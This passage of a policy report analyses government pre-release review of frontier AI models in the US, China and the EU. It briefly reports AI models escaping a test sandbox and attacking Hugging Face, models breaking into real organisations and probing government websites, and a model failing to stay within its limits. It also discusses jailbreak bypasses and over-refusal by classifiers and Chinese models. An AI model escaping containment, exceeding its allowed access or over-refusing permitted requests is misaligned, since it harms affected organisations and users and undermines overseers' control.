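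Officials cited no law requiring OpenAI to wait and announced no deadline, though Altman hoped for a general release within a couple of weeks. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). OpenAI's customers could not tell which changes officials had required.

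The two sides disagree on whether the government approved the release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a source who said the administration gave OpenAI a "green light". A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions rest entirely with companies. The official was formally right, since President Trump's executive order of 2 June made pre-release review voluntary. But OpenAI had submitted to tests and held back its product until officials were satisfied, which is close to approval regulation as Carpenter and Ezell define it.

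### Why a company may obey without a clear legal duty

OpenAI said it accepted the limited preview because this was the "strongest path to broader availability". It made that decision while Fable was unavailable to the public. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools" at its disposal if they did not follow the voluntary process. De Mooy infers that the laboratories probably thought resisting would hurt them more than complying.

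Such a threat can work even if officials are unlikely to carry it out. Suppose a developer expects that obeying a request will delay its release by 13 days, while an export-control order would keep the model off the market for 60 days, a figure invented for this example. If the developer cares only about days on the market, it should obey whenever it thinks refusal has more than about a 22% chance (13/60) of leading to an order.

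The figure would be 72% if calculated with the 18 days that the Fable controls lasted, but OpenAI could not have known on 26 June that they would end four days later. A market quoted in thezvi's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* put the chance that the government would end the ban on foreigners by 30 June at only 14%.

The calculation also leaves out the risk, harder to measure in days, that officials who feel defied will be more suspicious of the developer's next model or stop buying its products. Anthropic had recently experienced this. Kahn (2026) recounts in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose", because it wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models.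 In March, the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which barred defence contractors from using its models in their government work. Anthropic was challenging that label in court when the White House objected to the Glasswing expansion.

The companies may have had motives besides fear of punishment. Both had said publicly that their models could be dangerous, and OpenAI described its phased release partly as a response to uncertainty about what GPT-5.6 could do. OpenAI had also thought it might need to stagger the release, so some of the 13-day wait might have happened without the request.

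### Which responses went further than officials demanded

Anthropic's global shutdown went beyond the wording of the directive, because it also cut off US citizens. There was no other feasible way to comply on 12 June, but that is less certain by the end of the month. Mondaq reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say it might collect data on citizenship and nationality, which suggests that the company was considering verifying users' status. It might have been able to restore Fable to verified Americans before 30 June, although business customers would have had to keep it away from their foreign employees. To call the longer shutdown over-compliance, we would need evidence that a verification system was ready and that officials would have accepted it.

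The new classifier may be an example of defensive compliance. Anthropic says that every older model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration that Fable had written. If so, blocking the technique in Fable did little to hinder attackers and gave users more false alarms. But if officials insisted on the classifier, Anthropic did only what they required, and any excess caution was the officials'. Nobody has published the exact terms for lifting the controls, and Anthropic has a strong interest in the result of its tests on older models.

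Some of the developers' caution came before the government intervened. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before Fable's launch and deliberately set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. By the time of the preview, OpenAI had spent more than 700,000 hours of computing time, measured on a standard AI chip, searching for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Both companies could lose customers and reputation if criminals misused their models, so we can't attribute this work to uncertainty about what officials wanted.

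After 30 June, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to anyone, but it continued to coordinate with the government on which additional Glasswing partners should have access. The licence rules did not require this, but officials might not have tolerated less, since Lutnick had warned that he might change his mind. The White House's statement about GPT-5.6 implies that officials required nothing. That is hard to believe given the meetings and the list of approved customers, but if it is literally true, the entire preview was over-compliance.

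There is less evidence of under-compliance. The nearest example is that Amodei was reportedly reluctant to withdraw Fable when officials asked. The government responded with a binding order the same day. Neither company is known to have released a model in secret or avoided talks with the government.

There is stronger evidence that the government's decisions were unpredictable. The government helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, yet restricted the model three days after release over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor. OpenAI had been in close contact with officials for a month but was still surprised by the terms of its preview. Henry and Ottaviani's model predicts part of this unpredictability, since a regulator that hasn't committed to a standard can always ask for more.

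### The security case and the charge of arbitrary treatment

The government's best argument is that it had to act before it could be sure. Anthropic said the model underlying Fable was better at hacking than all but the most skilled human experts. A bypass that exposed only a few simple vulnerabilities might have led to a more serious one, and officials could not have taken back whatever a foreign intelligence service learned in the meantime. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* calls a fast and sweeping suspension the conservative choice, because the government can stop the export first and settle the technical dispute later. Kessler denied that a phone call from Amazon had prompted the order and said it rested on the government's own assessment of the risks.

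Anthropic replied that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, developers would have to stop releasing new frontier models. This is a good argument against a permanent ban based on Amazon's findings, but a weaker one against a pause of a few days to check them. The public can't judge how much checking was necessary, because officials have not released their evidence.

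In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein calls Lutnick's order a "standardless export letter" based on disputed facts and personality conflicts. He notes that Amodei himself had recently argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Representative Gregory Meeks objected that officials were increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone.

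Several facts support the suspicion that the government singled out Anthropic. The company was already in dispute with the Pentagon, and Sacks had publicly called it "woke" and accused it of trying to capture its regulators. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was not under export controls, although Anthropic says GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities. This would be clearly unequal treatment if those vulnerabilities were all that mattered, but officials may have been more concerned about what else a jailbreak could unlock in a more capable model.

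Other evidence suggests that hostility wasn't the main reason. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that some federal agencies wanted to use Mythos in April despite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. According to InfoQ (2026), Sacks wrote after the directive that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable to general release as soon as possible. Anthropic had also drawn attention to itself by warning that Mythos was too dangerous to release. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn, said a company that describes its product as a munition should expect the government to believe it.

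The restrictions on GPT-5.6 are the strongest evidence that Anthropic was not the only target, but they don't show that the government treated the two companies equally. OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received a binding order that took a product away from existing users. The difference might reflect favouritism, or the fact that Fable was already public and Anthropic had not agreed to withdraw it. Officials also made the request after critics had accused them of targeting Anthropic, which gave them a reason to appear consistent. Internal records showing how officials compared the models would be much better evidence than the outcomes of two cases.

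### Customers who lost access

Anthropic said Fable was available to hundreds of millions of people when the directive arrived. Those people could still use Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, so most of them lost some capability but kept the service. The loss could still hurt a business that had rebuilt its work around Fable. Legion, the company that sued, has employees in Canada and said that losing access had significantly harmed its business.

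The loss of Mythos 5 affected fewer organisations, but they were using it to defend computer systems. Although the restriction was meant to keep hacking tools from foreign attackers, it also kept friendly governments and companies from using the model for defence. Axios reports that this weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies. The partial lifting on 26 June restored access for approved US organisations that operate or protect critical infrastructure, while Anthropic's international partners had to wait longer.

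De Mooy points out that universities, health systems and banks now depend on models that the government can make unavailable without published criteria or a defined route to reinstatement. For multinational companies, a future order might also let American staff use a model but forbid them to share it with foreign colleagues. Keeping a second US supplier only partly protects against losing access. From 26 June until Anthropic restored Fable on 1 July, most businesses could use neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6.

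## The US pre-release review under Executive Order 14409

The government restricted Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 while it was still designing a regular process for reviewing new models. President Trump had called for one on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Officials had 60 days to work out the details and say they met the deadline. But the White House did not publish the result, so outsiders know the process only from the order and from what people briefed on it have told reporters.

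### What the order provides

The review focuses on hacking. The order directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and, where appropriate, others from the Pentagon. A model that was good at helping people design biological weapons but poor at hacking would apparently fall outside the definition.

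The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that this gives the final say to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Commerce Department, which contains both that institute and CAISI, has a consulting role in designing the process, but it isn't on the order's list of those the NSA director must consult about a particular model.

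The order also directed agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under this framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early. The order doesn't define a trusted partner, but it says early access is meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. Elsewhere it mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that might need such models for defence.

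Under the order, the 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". This may be much earlier than the public release, which news reports often describe as the end of the period. If a developer gives the government the full 30 days from 1 October, trusted partners get the model on 31 October. If the public release follows 13 days later, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the public gets the model 43 days after the government did. The order does not limit how long the partner stage can last.

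The order also does not require officials to reach a decision by the end of the 30 days. The developer can legally release the model whatever the officials find. If they discover a serious problem on day 29, they have to persuade the developer to wait or find the power to stop the release in some other law.

An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that Trump called off the signing of an initial version because he didn't want the government to slow innovation. *Out of Control* estimated that a model stays current for 10 to 15 months. By that estimate, 90 days would be 20% to 30% of the model's useful life, and 30 days would be 7% to 10%.

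The order's section on frontier models explicitly does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for releasing them, so officials can't cite the review as their authority for blocking a model. But another clause preserves agencies' existing powers, and the Commerce Department used its export-control powers against Fable ten days after Trump signed the order.

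The order ends with a standard clause saying that it creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government. A developer therefore couldn't sue on the basis of the order alone if officials kept a model for 50 days or leaked its secrets.

### The six parts of the gate

The table applies the six parts of an approval gate to the order. "Undefined" means the order doesn't settle the point, although the unpublished framework might.

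| Part | Status | What the order provides |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Secret | The NSA director designates models by their hacking ability, using a classified process |
| Criterion | Undefined | No test that a model must pass before release |
| Burden of proof | Undefined | Nothing on whether the developer must show safety or officials must show danger |
| Evidence | Partly secret, partly undefined | Classified benchmarks, and no list of what the developer should submit |
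| Review clock | Public but incomplete | Access for up to 30 days, with nothing on extensions or on what happens afterwards |
| Remedy | Undefined | No appeal, and no enforceable rights |

As written, the order lacks the central feature of approval regulation, since no official decides whether the developer may release the model. A licensing law would need a criterion for approval, but we wouldn't expect one in a voluntary review. Its absence becomes a problem only if developers believe they need the officials' agreement anyway.

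The classified threshold may be a rule for the NSA and an open-ended standard for everybody else. The agency could be perfectly consistent, applying the same tests and cut-off to every model, but developers still couldn't look them up. In the approval model from earlier, this is a fixed bar that the developer can't see. A company that has submitted several models will know roughly where the bar is, unlike one submitting its first. The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which helps those who receive them.

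Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to build a model that scores just under a threshold, or to train it to do well on the tests. Foreign governments might also learn from published tests which kinds of attack the NSA worries about most. These are good reasons to hide the tests, but not the procedure. De Mooy notes that export-control rules have for decades included public technical thresholds, such as the key lengths of encryption products, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. In *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), the law firm Cooley draws a similar contrast with the EU AI Act, whose criteria for classifying systems are public.

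The order directs the NSA to benchmark models whether or not companies cooperate, so Breaking Defense (2026) argues that developers can't opt out of the agency's part in the scheme. But it would be hard for the NSA to test an unreleased model that a developer refused to hand over. Although it could test the model after release, like any other customer, a designation would then come too late for a pre-release review.

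### What people have learned about the framework

On Monday 3 August, a White House official said the framework had been complete by the deadline. The White House wouldn't say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials presented it to a group that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

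Accounts differ on how much the companies knew before they were briefed. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details. Axios later reported that officials had shared a draft and that industry had sent back its "red lines". Perhaps some companies had commented on a draft but none had seen the final text. At the meeting, officials didn't let anyone scan or photograph the document, so even the companies that attended have mostly had to rely on memory.

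People familiar with the briefing told Axios that a covered model must be closed-source (the developer keeps the weights to itself), have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. According to Fortune (2026), the framework doesn't clearly define either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", which is surprising because the order asked for a threshold based on measured hacking ability. The classified part may contain such a threshold, in which case the companies know the general terms but not the number.

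Fortune also reports that officials want models as close to launch-ready as possible. This is reasonable, because the NRC spent much of its review of NuScale's reactor dealing with changes to an unfinished design, and tests of an early version may be a poor guide to the model that customers eventually use. But a developer that submits a nearly finished model has already spent almost all the money needed to build it, so each week of waiting is more expensive, and any changes officials request are hardest to make at that stage.

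Various administration officials run the review, rather than a single agency. This may bring in more kinds of expertise, but it may also make the outcome depend on which officials take part. A company that satisfied one group can't be sure of satisfying another a few months later.

Three people familiar with the policy told Politico that open-weight models are exempt (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026). According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. But The Daily Signal reported on 5 August that officials were considering extending the framework to open models.

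The exemption covers open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release, so an open model needs checking beforehand more than an equally capable closed one. The usual defence is that open models are less capable than the best closed ones. Dahlkamp and colleagues report that this was still true in August, but an exemption based on that gap would need changing if the gap closed. A voluntary American scheme also has little influence over Chinese developers of open models. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted by Axios, said the scheme was never going to be the right tool for models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen.

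Fortune found that smaller and open-source laboratories, though exempt from the review, feared customers would come to prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". If a hospital or bank treats the review as a seal of quality, a developer that can't get reviewed is at a disadvantage even though it avoids the delay. Stan (2026) makes a related complaint in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, that only the big companies have read the rules. Companies that weren't briefed also have to decide whether to volunteer for a process they know only from the news.

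In August, it was unclear which trusted partners would get early access, or whether any foreign government would qualify, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework also has no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that advanced models cause before release. In July, two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and carried out 17,600 hacking actions by Hugging Face's count. A review that starts when a model is nearly ready for launch would come too late to prevent that kind of harm.

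By September, groups on both the left and the right were asking the White House to publish the framework. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, wrote to the administration, and Tim Harper, who works there, told CBS News that the public had a right to know how the government was interpreting the law. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when the online journal Lawfare published a discussion of it, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The White House does not appear to have released any of it by early December.

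### Voluntary review or de facto licensing

Conner's article calls the scheme a "de facto" licensing system, and Ropes & Gray's title refers to its "mandatory implications". The argument behind these labels is that a developer's choice isn't free if refusing could lead to something worse. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence institute, discusses the order alongside the Fable directive. It argues that the order only hints at how much control the government might want over access to models, while the directive shows how tightly the government can control any laboratory.

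Companies have other reasons to stay on good terms with officials. The government is a large customer, and under the order it helps decide which organisations get a new model first. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), suggested that developers consider whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access. Lawyers give similar advice about many voluntary schemes, but if most developers allow for the 30 days, that period will become a normal part of a launch.

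The administration maintains that the review is voluntary. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, called the order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry to balance innovation and security". The clause ruling out mandatory licensing supports this view, as does Trump's refusal to sign the earlier version. Companies may also volunteer because the review is useful to them. NSA experts might find a weakness that the developer's testers missed, and fixing it before launch is much cheaper than a recall.

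Whether the review is de facto licensing depends on what happens to a developer that declines it. If a company released a covered model without review and faced no penalty, that would support the administration's account, while an export-control order imposed in response would support the critics'. Neither is known to have happened, though the public might not notice an unreviewed release that went unpunished, because nobody has to disclose who took part. The critics' best evidence is still the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6, but that came before the framework was finished, and officials could argue that they wrote the framework to replace such ad hoc decisions.

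The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises nearly the opposite worry, that there will be gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also notes that participating companies may face more probing questions about their model's architecture, training data and safety tests, and that collecting so much sensitive information in federal systems could attract attackers. The scheme could be too coercive for some companies and too weak for others, because a developer with large federal contracts and a recent dispute with the Pentagon may feel it has to take part, while a company with neither can decline.

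### The releases since August

Four closed models that American companies announced in September are the obvious places to look for the framework's effects.

| Model | Date | Known limits on access | Known government review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Released 1 September | Not established | Not established |
| GPT-6 Astra | Release began 3 September | Selected organisations first; the public version refuses advanced hacking requests | OpenAI says it submitted the model; length not established |
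| Claude Opus 5.5 | Released 22 September | Not established | Not established |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Announced 30 September | Restricted access at first | Not established |

"Not established" doesn't mean that there was no review. CBS News reports that neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even say whether they participated, so even a month-long review could go unmentioned when a model is released.

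Astra is the best-documented case. Altman said in early September that OpenAI had submitted the model for review and called the process "productive", but he did not say that officials had approved it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a staged launch, first to a limited set of organisations, then over the following days to paying ChatGPT users and through cloud services. Axios reported OpenAI's announcement that only a small group of testers would have access to the model's full hacking abilities.

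OpenAI's own policy could explain all of this. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its internal safety framework, one level above its recent models. A company that took its framework seriously would restrict such a model without being asked. But officials may also have asked for some of the limits, or for stricter ones than OpenAI had planned. To find out, we would need to compare OpenAI's launch plan from before the submission with what it did afterwards.

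Astra's release began exactly 30 days after the 4 August briefing, which is consistent with a full 30-day review that started on the day of the briefing. But OpenAI was holding back some of its own work for most of August, so the timing may be a coincidence. Fable 5.1 came out 28 days after the briefing. If officials reviewed it, they either took less than 30 days or started before they had shown companies the final framework. An earlier start is quite possible, because Semafor had reported that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way.

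### When a delay is evidence of pressure

Developers also held models back that autumn for reasons not obviously connected to the review. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks after its models broke into real organisations during tests. OpenAI paused training again in September, and the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites.

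The clearest case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. OpenAI shelved the model because it didn't reliably stay within its set limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited by Reuters. An outsider who counted postponed launches as a sign of regulatory pressure would have included this one, although the reported reason was a fault in the model.

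The companies' explanations aren't conclusive either. A company would generally rather be known for caution than for giving in to officials, and officials who say the scheme is voluntary don't want to be credited with a delay. A company may also act out of both caution and concern about officials. After the Fable directive, a developer whose agents had just probed government websites had an obvious reason to look responsible, and may have paused for longer than it would have otherwise. That would count as defensive compliance even if no official had contacted the developer.

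A review can also take place without delaying the release. If a developer needs six weeks to repair a safeguard and lets officials test the model during the last 30 days of that work, the review adds no delay. If the developer finishes the repair before submitting the model, the same review adds 30 days. Officials' preference for launch-ready models makes the second arrangement more likely, but the public record would show a 30-day review in both cases.

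Comparing covered models with exempt ones could help separate these causes. If the time between the end of training and release grew after August for closed American models but not for open-weight ones, the review would be a plausible cause. But the most capable models are closed, and their developers would probably test them for longer as their hacking abilities grew, even without a review. There are also so few releases that one troubled model, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, could account for the whole difference. Submission dates and written requests from officials would be better evidence than launch dates, but both are confidential.

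### The White House Accord as a second open standard

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The Accord is voluntary, and Trump described it as "morally binding".

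Each company promised four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

- "Robust internal controls" to monitor models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that they don't hack or access systems "in unintended ways".
- An internal team to check that these controls work.
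- An independent external auditor or evaluator to check them as well.
- An independent committee of the board of directors to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The Accord is broader than the executive order in some respects. The order's review deals with hacking and comes shortly before release, while the Accord also covers biological and chemical dangers and applies both during training and after release. But the Accord doesn't require a company to show the government anything before releasing a model.

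Its main terms are as open-ended as "acceptable risk". "Robust" could mean that a control catches 90% of escapes or that it catches 99.99%. The auditor assesses whether controls operate "as intended", so a company could pass by setting a low target for its controls. Critics quoted by AP objected to the vague language and to relying so heavily on companies to police themselves. AP also notes that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to.

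CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met the signatories on 3 December and announced dates for the companies' next steps. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, they are to have "minimum internal standards" for the controls, and they "will aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance.

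These milestones make the Accord more definite about procedure, since anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31. But they leave the content of the minimum standards open, so one company might set a demanding minimum and another a trivial one, and both would meet the deadline. The order of the dates is also awkward, because companies must hire their auditors a month before they have to finish the standards that the auditors would presumably check.

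The Accord can work as a second open-ended standard only if someone outside the companies applies it and imposes consequences. The law firm Baker Botts notes in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) that no formal mechanism does this, but it also reports that the Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation into leading AI companies over possibly unfair or deceptive practices. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials that is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. The commission could argue that a company deceived its customers by publicly promising robust controls it didn't have, and the company would then learn from an enforcement action what "robust" meant.

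Officials could also bring the Accord into the pre-release review, for example by asking to see the auditor's report before they finish reviewing a model. Neither the Accord nor the milestones provide for this, and there is no evidence that it has happened. If it did, a developer would have to guess what two undefined standards require, and a good result on the NSA's hacking tests would no longer be enough.

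The standards may yet become clearer. According to the Accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. The Super Intelligence Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That deadline would fall around 1 February 2027, the day after the companies' minimum standards are due. If officials published those standards and held every signatory to the same ones, the Accord would start to resemble a set of rules. Until then, each company has to interpret its own promises without knowing whether officials will agree.

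## Approval before release in China and enforcement after release in the European Union

China and the European Union have published much more about how they control AI models than the United States has about its pre-release review. In China, a company must register a public chatbot with the internet regulator before launching it. In the EU, a developer can release a frontier model without prior approval, but the European Commission can restrict it afterwards. Both systems rely partly on broad phrases, such as "socialist core values" in China and "acceptable" risk in Europe. Developers therefore have to guess what officials will accept, and they find out whether they guessed right before launch in China and after release in the EU.

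### How a company registers a chatbot in China

The main legal basis is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023. According to Sabio, in *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, the measures cover any service that offers AI-generated content to the public in mainland China, including services that other companies access through an API. They generally don't cover systems that only a company's own staff use.

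A covered service must go through a security assessment and a filing if it has "public-opinion attributes" or the ability to mobilise society. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) explains that China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and 2023 rules on synthetic media use the same phrase. The trigger has no user threshold, so it is itself open-ended, although a public chatbot that discusses the news would be hard to exclude.

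The procedure has five main steps:

1. The company works out which route applies. It needs a full filing if it trained, fine-tuned or independently runs the model. If its product only calls a model that somebody has already filed, it needs a simpler local registration.
2. It tests the model and prepares its documents. These usually include an application form, a safety assessment report, the user agreement, the rules it gave to the people who labelled its data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
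3. It applies to the internet regulator's office in its province, where officials check the documents and put questions to the model.
4. The provincial office passes the application to the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which reviews it again and issues a filing number.
5. After launch, the company displays the model's name and number in the product.

Under this procedure, officials test the model first, and the company can't lawfully launch it until they finish. That makes it approval regulation in practice, and a clearer case than the American review, though its Chinese name, *bei'an*, normally means putting something on record, which sounds like the registration schemes that Carpenter and Ezell distinguish from approval.

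China's rules do little to limit how long a review can take. The 2022 algorithm rules give officials 30 working days, but only once the application is complete, so an office that needs more time can ask for another document. The Interim Measures set no separate deadline for assessing a generative model.

### Exact percentages of loosely defined content

China's current technical standard contains the kind of numbers that American developers lack. The standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and helps officials handle filings. It developed from a 2024 technical document, AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, under which providers already assessed the safety of their own services.

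| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions designed to produce risky content | 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers contain none of 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | It refuses no more than 5% |
| Training data of each type, such as text or images | 4,000 items checked by people and 10% of the data by software | At least 96% acceptable in the human check and 98% in the software check |

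The company draws these questions from banks it writes itself. The bank for the first test must have at least 2,000 questions, and the banks for the other two must have at least 500 each. The company must update all three every month. It also needs a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, which it must update every week.

The limit in the third row is unusual because it restricts how cautious a model can be. A developer unsure which political questions are dangerous might want its model to refuse them all. That model would get a perfect score in the second test but fail the third, because the questions it must answer include some about China's political system, ethnic groups, history and national heroes. The developer therefore has to teach the model acceptable answers on these subjects, which is harder than teaching it to refuse.

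Even with published limits, a careful developer will aim above them. Suppose a model would refuse exactly the required 95% of the questions it should refuse. Tested on a random sample of 300 such questions, it would pass only about 57% of the time. Raising the true rate to 97% would be over-compliance with the written limit, but the developer has a good reason to do it, because the model would then pass about 98% of the time.

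The definition of a risky answer is a larger source of uncertainty. The 31 risks include "harming the national image", undermining social stability, spreading "false and harmful information" and any other content the law prohibits. Suppose the developer's staff find violations in 80 of 1,000 answers, which gives a passing score of 92%. If an official considers another 30 answers harmful to the national image, the score falls to 89% and the model fails. The required percentage is a rule in Kaplow's sense, but staff and officials still judge each answer by an open-ended standard.

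Besides the percentages, providers have a general legal duty. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) reports that they must respect "socialist core values" and avoid generating prohibited content. The law makes no exception for the 10% of answers that the standard allows to fail. The standard is formally a recommended one, and it does not oblige officials to register a service that meets its figures. A developer whose service passes every test could still worry about one answer about a national leader.

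Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft the standard, so they have a better idea of how officials read these words than companies that did not. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the American research group that translated the standard, doubts how far officials can enforce its stricter parts when Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

### Registrations and repeated attempts

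Companies had completed 1,245 full filings and 955 local registrations by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Beijing accounted for about a quarter of the full filings. It had 325 by 28 October, according to Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026).

The pace of filings has increased. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that the registry added 446 full filings in 2025, about 37 a month, for a total of 748. Companies completed about 40 a month in the first half of 2026 and about 64 a month from July to October. Officials are evidently not using the process to stop generative AI in general.

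The totals are less informative about frontier models. As ABC Color points out, they don't correspond to the number of models or companies, and most of the services are far from the frontier. The CAC's announcement also omits waiting times, the number of failed applications, and companies that gave up halfway. Faster growth in the totals could come from quicker reviews or more applicants.

Accounts from inside companies are rare. In *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024), the Financial Times quoted an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou whose model failed its first review. The reason wasn't clear to the company, so its staff asked people at other companies what they had done. They made changes, partly by guesswork, and passed on the second attempt. The process took months.

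This resembles the repeated applications in the approval model described earlier. In that model, a refused developer learns that the bar is above its current effort. The Hangzhou company learned that it had failed but not on which questions, so it couldn't be sure what to improve. A company in that position may tighten everything, including parts that were already good enough. This is one anonymous account from before the current standard, so we can't infer from it how common such failures are.

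Apple's experience shows how long a foreign company can wait. It began offering Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in the United States in October 2024. A headline dated 9 November 2026, which appeared alongside Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), reported that Apple had completed a filing to add tablets and laptops to the service in China. We can't attribute all of the two-year gap for those devices to officials, because Apple also had to find Chinese partners and adapt its product to their models.

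### Do refusals in Chinese models show over-compliance?

Chinese models refuse many more questions about Chinese politics than Western models do. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu put 145 such questions to four Chinese models and five from elsewhere. DeepSeek's model refused 36% and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama each refused fewer than 3%.

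Counting only explicit refusals may understate the restrictions. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) used a factorial experiment that changed the political subject of a request while keeping the task the same, and separately varied its "collective-action potential", meaning how far the text might help people organise. When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the Chinese models deflected the request or gave only limited help, instead of refusing, in 23% of their answers to political requests, compared with 2% in English.

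We might expect developers facing the limits in the Chinese standard to produce models that answer evasively. If a model may refuse no more than 5% of permitted questions, politely changing the subject might avoid the political risk without counting as a refusal. But the study doesn't establish that developers trained their models to do this, and the models could have learned to write evasively from official Chinese texts.

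Neither study shows over-compliance by itself, because we would also need to know *m*, the least restriction that officials would have accepted. A model that refuses a third of political questions may be refusing no more than officials require. The choice of questions also matters, because the standard probably requires a high refusal rate on questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and imprisoned dissidents, while the same rate on questions about provincial geography would far exceed what it requires.

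King, Pan and Roberts (2013) found that Chinese social media censors left up a lot of criticism of the government but removed posts that might lead to collective action. If officials want the same from AI models, a model that refuses harmless requests for criticism of the government is more cautious than it needs to be. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* finds that refusals can extend beyond requests related to organising.

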